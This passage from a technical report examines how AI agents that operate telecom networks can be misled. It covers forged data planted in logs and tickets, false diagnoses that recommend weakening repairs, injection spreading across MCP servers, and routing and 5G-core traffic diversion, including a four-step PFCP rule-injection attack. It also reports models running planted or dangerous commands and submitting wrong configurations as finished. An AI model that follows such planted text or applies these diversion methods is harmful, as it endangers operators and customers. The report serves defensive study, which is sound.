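The agent then continues the operator's task using forged facts. For example, a customer's description might imitate the layout of a second ticket, so that the agent sees a message from the operations centre that the centre never sent. Ordinary software would reject a clumsy imitation, but a language model may accept it. In tests of six models on JSON, a common format for structured data, 31% to 43% of the forgeries worked, depending on the model. Against agents with current defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and forged data in up to 50%. Most of these defences try to keep the agent from obeying commands in the data, but forged data need not contain any. The attack also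 worked on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged the reports.

### Where outsiders' text enters telemetry

An error message is of little use to an engineer without the input that caused the error, so good software records both. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider that logs exactly what clients send also passes attackers' text to every program that later reads the log. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list some of the fields that outsiders fill in: requested web addresses, browser identification strings, looked-up domain names, and usernames in failed logins, whether or not those usernames exist.

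Operators' customer portals and apps have all these fields, and telecommunications adds others. A phone requests a data network by name, and on many phones the owner can edit that name in the settings. Voice call signalling can carry a display name and a description of the calling software. A home router that the operator manages may report the names customers have given their devices.

Partners' systems also supply text. An engineer who shuts down a BGP connection to a neighbouring network can attach a message of up to 255 bytes, which the neighbour's router can log. Network functions in a 5G core, including those of roaming partners, can return errors with a free-text explanation. Tickets consist mostly of free text and may come from customers, suppliers or other operators.

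Some of these fields are more useful to an attacker than others. The name of a data network can hold a few words at most, while a ticket can hold a complete false report. The operator's software may also log only an error code and discard the text, so the operator has to check each field to learn what its agents can see.

### A false diagnosis from an outsider

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud applications. The assumed attacker can use the application's public website but has no special rights and does not know which agent or model the company uses.

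The attacker's software first maps the pages and forms that accept input. It then sends requests designed to fail, such as those for pages or users that do not exist, with the deceptive text in the fields it can change. The application logs the failures, often including the text. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 log entries containing the text. The errors can also trigger an alert that activates the agent. The test systems raised one after more than 100 failed requests within 60 seconds.

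The deceptive text offers a plausible cause for the errors under investigation and recommends a repair that would weaken the system, rather than telling the agent to abandon its task. In one run, the agent examined the metrics, reached the logs at its fifth step and concluded that an outdated web server was causing the errors. It recommended an upgrade from a software source named by the attacker, which would have let the attacker install any program.

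The team tested three applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service), two agent designs, and the models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to induce one of three harmful repairs: adding a hostile software source, returning a component to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The team ran each combination five times, for 180 runs in total. An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the intended repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model judged the runs, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand.

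The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, the more capable model. The rate ranged from 97% on the social network to 82% on the hotel service, where the attacker could write only to the recorded web addresses and the encoding garbled the text. In a separate test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert. Even the most resistant combination of agent and model accepted the false repair in 11 of 15 runs.

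Ordinary prompt injections did much worse. The researchers tried ten standard texts, such as commands to ignore all previous instructions, three times each against the easiest target, and none worked. In more than half of these runs, the agent recognised the text as hostile. A company that tested its agent only with such texts would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a method for generating varied attacks, notes more generally that a test can overstate an agent's robustness if it omits a technique.

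Two commercial filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, missed every deceptive text, and DataSentinel, a research detector, missed 85%. None of the three flagged a harmless entry.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

The team's defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text from outsiders instead of trying to recognise which of it is deceptive. Before the agent goes into service, the company runs the attack software on its own application with a harmless marker in place of the deceptive text. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders can write. A language model drafts a pattern for each type of entry found, which produced 84 patterns for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. During operation, AIOpsShield uses these patterns to replace the outsiders' text with neutral labels such as "User 12". The same input always receives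 the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused many errors. Engineers can read the original text.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks worked. To test whether it impaired normal performance, the researchers gave an agent 12 fault-finding tasks, three times each, without attacks. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the agent never solved five of the 12 tasks in either condition, so those tasks could not reveal a loss. The faults were also internal (a misconfigured port and a missing database user), so text from outsiders hardly mattered. In a mobile network, however, a fault may affect only phones that request one misspelt data network. The agent would see that the failed requests share a label, but it would not see the misspelling that explains the failures.

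Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that the preparatory run may miss a place where outsiders can write, that some telemetry has no regular structure to match, and that a hostile tool could feed text to the agent directly. Software updates that change the log format would presumably require a new run.

### Results on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including some newer than GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). Each model saw 32 deceptive entries in cloud logs and related records, five times each, and could run commands, which the test software intercepted. For comparison, each model also saw ten harmless records five times each.

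| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
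| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command and flagged the injection in 72% of trials. But it ran some other dangerous command in 19% of trials, compared with none when the records were harmless, so recognising an attack evidently did not keep it from being affected. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with deceptive ones, which suggests a general readiness to act more than an effect of the injections. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the part of a command that would have sent data to an outsider, then ran the rest.

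Two short sentences in the prompt, instructing the agent to investigate and report without fixing anything, cut the share of planted commands that were run to 30% for Llama 3.3 and below 2% for every other model. That is a large improvement, but an agent without permission to make changes could not have run any of them. The cloud providers' filters performed as badly as in the USENIX study. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 deceptive entries and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format.

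*LogJack* mixes crude and disguised texts, so its rates are not directly comparable with the 90% in the USENIX study. It shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, and models released since April may well resist better. But the experiments of Choi and colleagues suggest that an agent can become very good at ignoring planted commands and still believe planted facts.

### From cloud applications to a telecom network

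Much of the attack on cloud applications would also apply to an operator, because its customer portal and apps are web applications too. Modern 5G cores often run on similar cloud software, and their functions exchange web-style requests and log the failures. An agent connected to the OSS may read the logs of all these systems.

Outsiders have less opportunity to plant deceptive text in the core's own logs. A subscriber cannot normally send web requests to the AMF or SMF, and the phone's messages reach them in a compact binary format that leaves little room for a false diagnosis. The hotel service shows that the attack can work through a restricted channel, but its web addresses had more room than most fields in a phone's messages. Errors from a single phone are also unlikely to trigger an alert in a network with millions of subscribers, although an agent that inspects logs on a schedule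 could find them without one.

An attacker would also have to recommend a different harmful repair. Core software generally comes from the equipment supplier, so a recommendation to install something from a public source would look odd. Restarting a function, returning to an older version or switching off a check would look normal, but an outsider would need to know the operator's procedures to describe such a repair convincingly. An attacker at a supplier or partner network is more likely to know those procedures and can also write longer messages.

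*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to this work. It gives an agent an engineer's task, such as investigating unstable BGP routes, and a ticket, alert, log excerpt, procedure or chat message. The agent then chooses one of six simulated tools. Four are low-risk, one reveals the network's layout and one applies a configuration change. Of the 130 scenarios, 40 contain crude instructions and 40 contain plausible claims, such as that a manager has already approved the change. The rest contain no attack, and in ten of those the correct action is an approved configuration change. The table gives the share of attacks that led to an unsafe action, across three small open models.

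| Protection | Crude instructions | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by the same model, without the text | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against the approval record | 0% | 0% |

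The last protection is software outside the model that allows a configuration change only if the operator's change-management record contains an approval for that tool, device and change in the current maintenance window. It allowed all 30 legitimate changes (ten scenarios with three models), while blocking the tool stopped all 30. Blocking the tool also left the network's layout exposed, and the agent retrieved the layout in all 12 trials in which the planted text asked for it.

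The approval check scored perfectly largely because of how the test was designed. None of the attack scenarios had a matching approval on record, and the researchers assumed that attackers could not alter the records. The test still shows that such a check can block unapproved changes while allowing approved ones, which the prompt-based protections could not guarantee.

The other figures are less certain to apply to a working network, because the scenarios are invented, the agent takes only one step, and the models have just seven or eight billion parameters. Results also varied widely between models. With the second check, 29% of attacks still succeeded on Qwen2.5 and none did on Llama 3.1, yet a larger Llama model did worst in *LogJack*. An operator therefore has to test the exact model and set-up it intends to use.

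### Could an injection spread from one part of the network to another?

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, such as a database query, that any compatible agent can find and call. *ORION* (2026), a design for radio networks with open interfaces, uses MCP to connect an agent to network controllers and performance databases.

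Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, warn that TeleMCP, a version of MCP for telecommunications, could spread an injection between the radio, transport and core networks because it carries information between them in a common form. They illustrate this risk but do not test it with an attack experiment.

The operator would first have to connect all three parts of its network in this way. Gajjar, Shen and Shah (2025) built the TeleMCP prototype to work with radio development software, and their paper, *Tele-LLM-Hub*, leaves standardisation to future work. The hostile text would then have to influence the first agent. The example in the warning is an open command to ignore earlier rules, the type that failed every time in the USENIX study, but an attacker could use a false diagnosis instead.

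Planted text can mislead the next agent only if it is passed on. TeleMCP converts raw logs into structured records with labels for their origin, and the user selects which fields the agents share. If they share only the name, time and direction of each message, the attacker's sentences are not passed on. If they share error texts or each other's explanations, the false diagnosis can spread. Explanations are riskier than error texts because the second agent receives the attacker's claim as another agent's finding. In the NGMN Alliance's sketch of fault repair, a coordinating agent compares evidence from a radio agent and a core agent. If both had read the same planted text, they would appear to confirm each other.

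Even then, the injection can damage the core only if the receiving agent, or someone who acts on its advice, can change something there.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) report experiments on ordinary MCP. They note that the original specification sets no boundaries between servers connected to the same agent, so output from one can influence calls to another. They tested agents with two to five servers, one of which the attacker controlled. With two servers, 58% of attacks succeeded, and 34% also compromised operations on another server. With five, the figures were 78% and 72%.

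These attackers had far more power than an outsider who can only trigger log entries. Attackers could still realistically gain control of a server where operators install other companies' software, and *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in open radio networks, lists malicious third-party applications among the threats. But the models in the MCP experiment all date from 2024, and the tools handled files, code, databases and chat messages. The results make it plausible that an attack could spread between telecom agents, but they are weak evidence of how often that would happen.

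Separating servers makes attacks that cross between them less likely to succeed, but agents also complete fewer of their normal tasks. Without any separation, 61% of these attacks succeeded and agents completed 94% of their tasks. When a user had to approve each transfer of data, attack success fell to 32% and task completion to 87%. A complete ban on transfers reduced attack success to 9% and task completion to 62%. Operators want cross-domain agents because some faults involve several parts of the network, so a complete ban would remove much of the agents' value. Sharing numbers and fixed codes but no free text looks like a better compromise, though Maloyan and Namiot did not test it.

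### Why an engineer might approve the repair

If an agent can only propose changes, the attacker must also convince the person who reviews them. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often make this easier. In the web-server example, the agent looked up the exact software version and added it to the diagnosis, although the attacker's text did not mention it. The engineer would then read a false conclusion supported by accurate internal details that an outsider would not be expected to know.

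The attacker chooses a repair that looks routine. The most successful of the three repairs, at 93%, was returning to an older version, which is a normal response to many faults. The errors are also real, and if the attacker stops sending bad requests once the repair is in place, the errors disappear and the repair appears to have worked.

Engineers may see only the agent's summary. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini synthetic records of network attacks and asked for classifications, summaries and recommended responses. The summaries were the easiest to corrupt. When planted text imitated the end of the log and added a false verdict, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or reported that no action was necessary. None labelled the event harmless, so software checking for wrong labels would have missed them. Restricting the summaries to fixed templates lowered the rate to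 38%. The study covers only one small, older model, but it suggests that a fluent summary is a poor basis for approval.

An agent's reference to the logs does little to show that a command is safe. In *LogJack*, Devstral 2 justified a planted command by correctly saying that the logs documented the solution, which the attacker had put there. An approval screen could help by showing the original entry and whether an outsider could have written it.

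None of these studies tested whether engineers would accept the false diagnoses. An engineer who knows the network well would probably reject an unfamiliar software source, but a restart or an older version is less suspicious. If the engineer approves the change, the approval check in *NetInjectBench* no longer protects against it, because the change has a genuine approval on record.

### Comparing the defences

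Suppose a roaming partner's system returns hundreds of errors, each with an explanation that a security check in the operator's core is at fault and should be switched off.

If software removes the free text, the agent sees a rise in errors from one partner, all with the same label. The false explanation cannot influence the agent, however easy the model is to mislead. This is the most dependable defence for logs, provided that the software recognises every field outsiders can fill in. But if the explanation is true, the agent loses the quickest way to find the cause. The method is also of little use for tickets, because the agent has to work on the customer's text.

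Tracking untrusted data means keeping the explanation and recording that it came from outside. The operator can then refuse automatic changes based on such text, or show its source to an engineer. Software outside the model has to keep this record, since an attacker can forge a label within the text. To avoid copying large volumes of telemetry, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, digital fingerprints and labels that point to the original. A harder problem is that an engineer can't tell from a diagnosis which sentences influenced it. A cautious system would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading the explanation as untrusted, and because so many logs contain outsiders' text, that might include almost every diagnosis.

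The operator can also separate the agent that reads from the component that acts. The reading agent passes on only values chosen from fixed lists, such as the fault type and the affected function, so the acting component never sees the partner's text. An attacker then cannot introduce a new command but can still influence which values the agent chooses. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted GPT-4o-mini to fixed labels, planted claims of authority still led it to classify 33% of attacks as harmless. The rate was 15% when they instead only marked the log fields as untrusted.

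Separation therefore works best if the acting component checks the choice against evidence that the text cannot alter. In the roaming example, the component could use the core's own counters to see whether the security check had rejected any of the partner's messages. If it had rejected none, the explanation would be false, and the component could refuse to switch the check off without judging whether the text was hostile.

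Filters and warnings in the prompt are easy to add and stop some attacks, so they are worth including. But disguised text passed most of the filters in these tests, and the best prompt wording in *NetInjectBench* still let through more than a quarter of the plausible claims. An agent with execute access to the core therefore needs protection that still works when the model treats an attacker's text as true.

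## How AI access can divert or block traffic

A planted sentence or a false reading does harm only when it leads to a change in the network. For customers' traffic, that change can happen in four places: at the border with other networks, on the operator's internal routers, in the central controller that programs those routers, and in the mobile core, which assigns each session to a gateway.

A harmful change may cause an outage or a detour, and a detour becomes an interception if someone on the new path records or alters the packets. Interception is the hardest of the three to arrange, because the attacker needs equipment on the new path with enough capacity for the traffic and must forward the packets so that customers don't notice an outage.

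### Why the more specific route wins

BGP routers announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. A /22 leaves ten bits free and so covers 1,024 addresses, while a /24 covers 256.

Suppose an operator holds 198.51.100.0/22, which runs from 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.103.255, and announces it as a single route. Another network then announces 198.51.102.0/24, a quarter of that block. Routers elsewhere store both routes and send each packet along the matching route with the longest prefix. A packet for 198.51.101.20 matches only the /22 and goes to the operator. A packet for 198.51.102.77 matches both, so it follows the /24 to the other network.

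BGP compares path lengths only between routes for the same prefix, so traffic follows the intruder's /24 even if its path crosses six networks and the path of the operator's /22 crosses only one. The operator can respond by announcing the same /24, which splits the traffic between the two according to path length and each network's preferences. It usually can't override the intruder's route with a /25, because most networks reject prefixes longer than /24.

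An AI system with execute access to the border routers can announce prefixes, withdraw them, and choose which neighbours receive them. Withdrawing a prefix causes an outage for the customers in it unless a broader route still covers them. *Cloudflare's Outage Shows Why One Script Can Still Break the Internet* (McNeece, 2026) describes a clean-up script that withdrew 1,100 customer prefixes. Outsiders often notice a strange prefix before the operator does, because public route collectors record announcements from around the world. The system can also choose which neighbour carries customers' outgoing packets. This is harder to spot because it involves no announcement and appears only in the records of the operator and its neighbours.

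### Two hours in June 2019

Traffic optimisers sometimes use longest-prefix matching to move part of the traffic for a large address block to a better link. The software creates more specific routes for that part of the block. This works well as long as the invented routes stay inside the network.

On 24 June 2019, DQE Communications, an American network provider, leaked routes that its optimiser had created for other companies' addresses. These included /21s inside /20 blocks that belonged to the web infrastructure company Cloudflare. DQE passed the routes to Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to Verizon, which passed them to much of the internet. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, reconstructed the event from public routing records. Of the 20 Cloudflare routes whose times Levy lists, 16 appeared within 13 seconds of the first.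 The leak lasted just over two hours and affected about 2,400 networks.

According to the Internet Society's *BGP super-blunder*, traffic for Facebook, Cloudflare and others went to DQE and Allegheny, which could not carry it. The result was mostly an outage. An attacker with more capacity could have forwarded the packets and hidden the diversion for longer.

The software was a conventional optimiser, but an AI system with the same access could produce the same routes, and an engineer could not step in within 13 seconds. The spread also depended on missing filters at several companies. DQE could have attached a standard tag that tells neighbours not to pass a route on, and Verizon could have checked its customer's announcements against a public registry. Telia, NTT and AT&T were unaffected because they reject any route from one of the largest international networks if another of those networks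 appears further along the path. AT&T was also protected because it checked the origin of routes.

### What origin validation checks

Every network that uses BGP has a number, and each route lists the networks it has crossed, ending with the origin, the network that first announced it. To protect a block of IP addresses, its holder publishes a signed record called a route origin authorisation, which names the network that may announce the block and the longest prefix it may use.

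A router that validates origins looks up every record whose block contains the announced prefix. If it finds none, the result is "not found", and networks normally accept the route. If at least one record lists the route's origin and allows a prefix of that length, the route is valid. Otherwise it is invalid, and the router can discard it. Cloudflare's records allowed prefixes no longer than /20, so the optimiser's /21s were invalid at any network that checked.

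The table applies these rules to the /22 from the example. The operator's number is 64500, and the two right-hand columns show the results when its record allows prefixes up to /22 and up to /24.

| Event | Record allows up to /22 | Record allows up to /24 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator announces the /22 | Valid | Valid |
| Operator announces a /24 within it | Invalid | Valid |
| Another network announces the /24 under its own number | Invalid | Invalid |
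| Another network announces the /24 with 64500 falsely placed at the end of the path | Invalid | Valid |
| Operator withdraws the /22 | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

Origin validation is good at stopping other networks from announcing an operator's addresses, whether deliberately or by accident. It offers much less protection against an AI system inside the operator, which announces the operator's own addresses under its own AS number. The system could announce the /22 only through a congested link, or make a good path look longer so that traffic arrives elsewhere, and both routes would pass validation. A record limited to /22 blocks stray /24s at networks that validate, which is a good reason to keep the limit tight. But some operators allow /24s so that they can redirect part of a block during an attack.

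The records also need protection. An AI system that can edit them through the operator's registry account can name the wrong origin and make the operator's genuine routes invalid. Networks that validate routes would then discard the genuine ones, even though nothing had changed on the operator's routers.

### Route leaks and path validation

A route leak occurs when a network passes a genuine route to a neighbour that should not receive it. A network may share its customers' routes with any neighbour, but it should pass routes learned from a provider, or from a peer with which it exchanges traffic directly, only to its customers. A network that breaks this rule can draw traffic between other companies onto links that it did not size to carry it.

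An automated change at Cloudflare caused a route leak on 22 January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that the company wanted a router in Miami to stop announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá. The automation deleted the reference to a list of those addresses from nine export rules. Each rule had accepted only internal routes on that list. Without it, the rules accepted every internal IPv6 route, including those that Cloudflare had learned from peers such as Meta. The router announced these routes to its other neighbours for 25 minutes, and at the peak it discarded about 12 gigabits per second of traffic that it should not have received.

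An engineer reviewing this change would have seen nine deletions and no additions, which looks as if the router will announce less. An AI agent, or a person approving its proposal, could be misled in the same way.

Origin validation could not have helped, because the leaked routes still ended in Meta's network number, but path validation could have. Under Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network publishes a signed list of its providers. When the transit company Lumen receives a route from its customer Cloudflare, every earlier step in the path should lead from a customer to one of that customer's providers. Meta would not list Cloudflare as a provider, because the two are peers, so Lumen could reject the route. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* notes that some forged paths still require a simpler check that the first network in the path is the neighbour that sent the route.

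RFC 9234, another internet standard, prevents leaks at their source. Two neighbouring routers agree on their roles, such as customer and provider, when they connect, and they mark routes that may go only to customers. Herdes and Strickx call this the only way to prevent leaks from one's own network that does not depend on its routing policy. This suits AI access well, because if a system is allowed to edit policies but not roles, a bad export rule it writes will not leak the routes. But none of these checks will detect a system moving the operator's traffic from one legitimate provider to another, because the origin and the path are both genuine.

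### Steering inside the operator's network

Routers within one operator's network usually share a map of the links between them, assign each link a weight, and send packets along the path with the lowest total weight. Suppose one path from a gateway site to the border has two links with a weight of 10 each, and the alternative has two with a weight of 15 each. Traffic takes the first path because its total is 20 rather than 30. If an AI system raises the weight of one link on the first path from 10 to 25, that path's total becomes 35 and all the traffic moves to the second.

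The effect then depends on the second path's spare capacity. In this example, each path can carry 100 gigabits per second and the first was carrying 70. If the second was carrying 20, its load rises to 90 and customers notice at most a small delay. If it was already carrying 40 in the evening, it receives 110 and starts to drop packets.

Other settings, such as static routes, take effect more abruptly. A static route fixes the next router for a set of addresses and overrides routes learned from BGP. If it points to a dead end, the traffic is lost, and if two static routes point at each other, the traffic loops between them. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of small edits by introducing realistic faults into synthetic networks of 20 to 754 routers. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration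 lines and 6.8% of the network's requirements, such as one router being able to reach a given prefix. In the worst case, about half of the requirements changed.

Public route collectors do not show a detour inside an operator's network, because the operator's announcements to other networks stay the same. Engineers can detect the detour from link counters or by tracing a test packet, if they know which path to expect. Interception requires a compromised router or a tapped line on the new path. An AI system that can lower the routing metric of a chosen link can steer traffic through such a point.

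### Central controllers

Changing a link's cost moves all the traffic that used the link. A central routing controller can move a single customer's traffic onto a separate path and leave all other traffic where it is, which makes it the best place inside the transport network for a targeted interception. It is also the best place there to cause a quick outage, because a single request can reconfigure many routers.

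Engineers often use the controller's map to see where traffic goes, so an attacker who controls both the AI system and the controller could keep the map looking normal while traffic is diverted. Counters collected directly from the routers give the operator a separate view. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends an architecture in which a language model prepares changes, while controllers, verification and authorisation outside the model govern how those changes are carried out. In this design, how much a misled model can do depends on the controller's permissions.

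If a learned optimiser instructs the controller, an attacker may be able to divert traffic without access to the AI system. In the earlier example, the two paths carry 70 and 20 gigabits per second. An attacker who sends 25 gigabits per second of real traffic over the first path raises its load to 95, and an optimiser that balances the load may respond by moving 35 to the second. If the attacker has equipment on the second path, some customers' packets now pass through it. When the attacker stops, the optimiser may move the traffic back, and repeating the attack would cause brief traffic losses with each swing.

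In this attack, the attacker has to pay for the bandwidth and can't choose which 35 gigabits move. Using a compromised router to report a false load would be cheaper. *Rogue Cell* demonstrated a similar attack on a radio network, in which a cell with falsified performance figures attracted phones. This makes false reporting a plausible attack on a transport optimiser, but doesn't show how often it would succeed. Limits on how much traffic the optimiser may move at once would reduce the attacker's gain.

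### How often language models get routing wrong

An AI agent can also misroute traffic by writing the wrong configuration, with no attacker involved. Several groups have measured how often this happens, and the results depend heavily on the task.

Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models 231 broken networks to repair, each with between one and eight types of fault. For each network, a model received the configuration files and a list of the violated requirements, and produced one repair. A verifier then simulated the repaired network. Suppose a fault breaks ten requirements, and a repair restores six of them but breaks two others. Both scores are calculated out of twelve, the ten requirements broken by the fault plus the two broken by the repair, so the fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. The table gives averages for five of the models, and the last column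 counts only repairs that restored all the violated requirements without breaking any others.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Networks fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks as GPT-5.2 and did less than half as much new damage, so an operator that compared only fix scores could choose the riskier model. When a network had several faults, models also tended to stop after finding only some of them.

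Testing models on a single attempt is harsh, because engineers check their work. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let models read files as needed, edit in steps and consult the verifier as they worked. GPT-5 mini's regression rate fell from 13.3% to 1.3%, but its fix score rose only from 33.9% to 40.8%. Without the verifier, its fix score was 45.2% and its regression rate was 4.4%. The verifier's feedback evidently made the model more cautious, which is preferable in a core network, but someone else would still have to do most of the repair.

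Agents do much better on small, well-defined tasks. In *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents configured emulated routers through their normal command line, with up to 20 steps to inspect, change and test the network. The best of eight set-ups, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 85.2% of 480 tasks, and the weakest, using a small Qwen3 model, completed 4.6%. The best set-up submitted a wrong configuration as finished in 3.3% of its runs.

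Such an error can arise easily, as it did in one of the successful runs. The agent added a rule that made one path less attractive for a prefix, then added another rule for a different prefix on the same connection. The router accepted the second rule without a warning and discarded the first. The agent discovered this only because it checked the resulting routes. Liu and colleagues also warn that their tests mainly check for the behaviour the task requires, so a configuration can pass while it leaks routes or breaks something outside the task.

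Agents score lower still on larger and more realistic tasks. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reported average scores of 13% to 38% on large-scale network tasks.

An agent should be able to predict which paths will move before a change. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on generated data-centre networks. GPT-5.4, with tools for finding the relevant configuration lines, predicted the paths before and after a change with 99.5% accuracy in networks of 50,000 routers. A conventional analysis program ran out of memory at 8,000 routers. When several changes interacted or the path crossed between data centres, the agent's accuracy fell from over 90% with dozens of routers to a little over 70% with thousands.

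The 99.5% accuracy is impressive, but at 200 predictions a day it still means an average of one error a day. The generated networks also have a very regular layout, unlike a national operator's network that has grown over decades. However, models newer than most of those tested are already available and may well do better. None of the studies gave engineers the same tasks, so they cannot show whether an agent is more or less reliable than the staff it would assist.

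### The mobile core's choice of gateway

An AI system can influence which UPF the SMF chooses as a session's gateway by changing the list of available gateways, their priorities or the load figures the SMF uses. If it removes every gateway for a region, phones there will register normally but have no data connection.

With execute access to the SMF, the system can divert traffic far more precisely. 5G allows the SMF to insert an additional UPF, called an uplink classifier, into an existing session. The classifier sends packets for chosen destinations to a different exit and leaves the rest on their original path. Operators use this feature to direct traffic to a nearby server, such as one for games or factory machines. An attacker could use it to route one person's connections to a particular bank through a machine the attacker chooses.

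Neither BGP monitoring nor the transport routers would reveal this diversion, because every router correctly delivers packets to the address that the gateway specifies. The evidence is in the session rules held by the SMF and UPF. The customer may not notice a diversion that starts with a new session. Moving an existing session to a different main gateway usually gives the phone a new address and briefly interrupts its connections, but mobile users are used to such interruptions.

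### How core functions find and trust each other

A core network may run many copies of each function, so a function that needs another must first find a suitable copy. Functions register with a directory called the Network Repository Function (NRF). Each registration lists the function's type, address and services, and can include its priority, capacity and current load. When the AMF needs an SMF, it requests a list of candidates from the NRF and picks one, partly based on these figures. If the NRF accepted a false registration with high priority and low load, that registration could attract requests.

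3GPP's design has two safeguards. Functions present certificates to each other when they connect, which establishes the caller's identity. The caller also obtains a signed token from the NRF that specifies the permitted caller, the service, the type of function that can accept the token, and its expiry time. The receiving function checks the signature and these details before it responds. The token flaw that *Cross-Service Token* found in free5GC shows that software can get these checks wrong.

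The N4 interface between the SMF and the UPF uses PFCP, a protocol that predates this system and has no tokens. 3GPP expects operators to encrypt and authenticate the connection separately unless they protect it another way, such as physically. In practice, operators have often relied on the isolation of the core and left internal interfaces without strong cryptographic protection. That isolation becomes harder to guarantee as core software moves to shared cloud platforms.

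### Misplaced trust in core software

In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore examined what happens when an attacker can send messages to these internal interfaces. They started with 22 known security flaws in two open-source cores. In 12 cases the software accepted malformed messages, in eight it accepted well-formed messages with impossible or inconsistent values, and in two it reserved memory or other resources without checking that any remained. All 22 flaws arose because the software assumed that messages from inside the core could be trusted.

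The researchers then built iFinder, a system of AI agents that looks for more flaws of this kind. One agent finds places where the software uses a value from a message in a risky way, then traces the code backwards to see whether anything checks the value first. A second agent uses the 3GPP specification to find earlier messages in the same procedure, because the software may have already checked the value when handling them. A third writes an attack, runs it on a test network, reads the logs and revises the attack up to five times. In a trial on the 22 known flaws, iFinder found 15 on average and made 12 false reports.

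iFinder found 84 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source 4G and 5G cores, and developers have confirmed 83 of them. The user plane function (UPF) had 37, more than any other function. Most of the flaws let an attacker crash a function, which causes an outage for every session it handles. iFinder took about 12 minutes on average to examine a core, so attackers with similar tools could search just as quickly.

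One flaw allows something quieter than a crash. The UPF holds numbered rules for each session that state which packets to match and where to send them. Each rule also has a precedence value, and the UPF applies the matching rule with the lowest value first. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker opens a PFCP association with the UPF, as an SMF would.
2. The victim's phone connects, and the real SMF installs the normal rules for its session.
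3. The attacker sends a request to modify that session, with a rule that reuses an existing rule's number but has a lower precedence value and forwards packets to the attacker.
4. The UPF accepts the duplicate, places it ahead of the genuine rule and sends the victim's outgoing traffic to the attacker.

The duplicate rule works like the more specific route in BGP. The genuine rule is still in place, but the equipment no longer reaches it.

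Lin and colleagues carried out the whole attack on an open-source core and then reproduced it on two commercial 5G cores with default settings. The tests took place in a vendor's laboratory, not in an operator's live network, although Fierce Network's *AI agents expose 5G core security risks for telecom operators* describes the two commercial cores as commercial deployments. One supplier has fixed the flaw, and the other was still working on a fix when the paper appeared in July. The attack diverts only what the phone sends, and the customer's connection stops working unless the attacker forwards those packets.

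The attacker must first reach N4, which should be impossible from outside. The researchers considered a cloud configuration error that exposes the interface, and a phone that hides PFCP messages inside its ordinary data traffic. The second worked against five of the seven open-source cores. The Hacker News' *RANsacked* (2025) reports on a study that found 119 flaws in 4G and 5G software, some of which could also give an attacker a foothold in the core.

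### If an AI component is compromised

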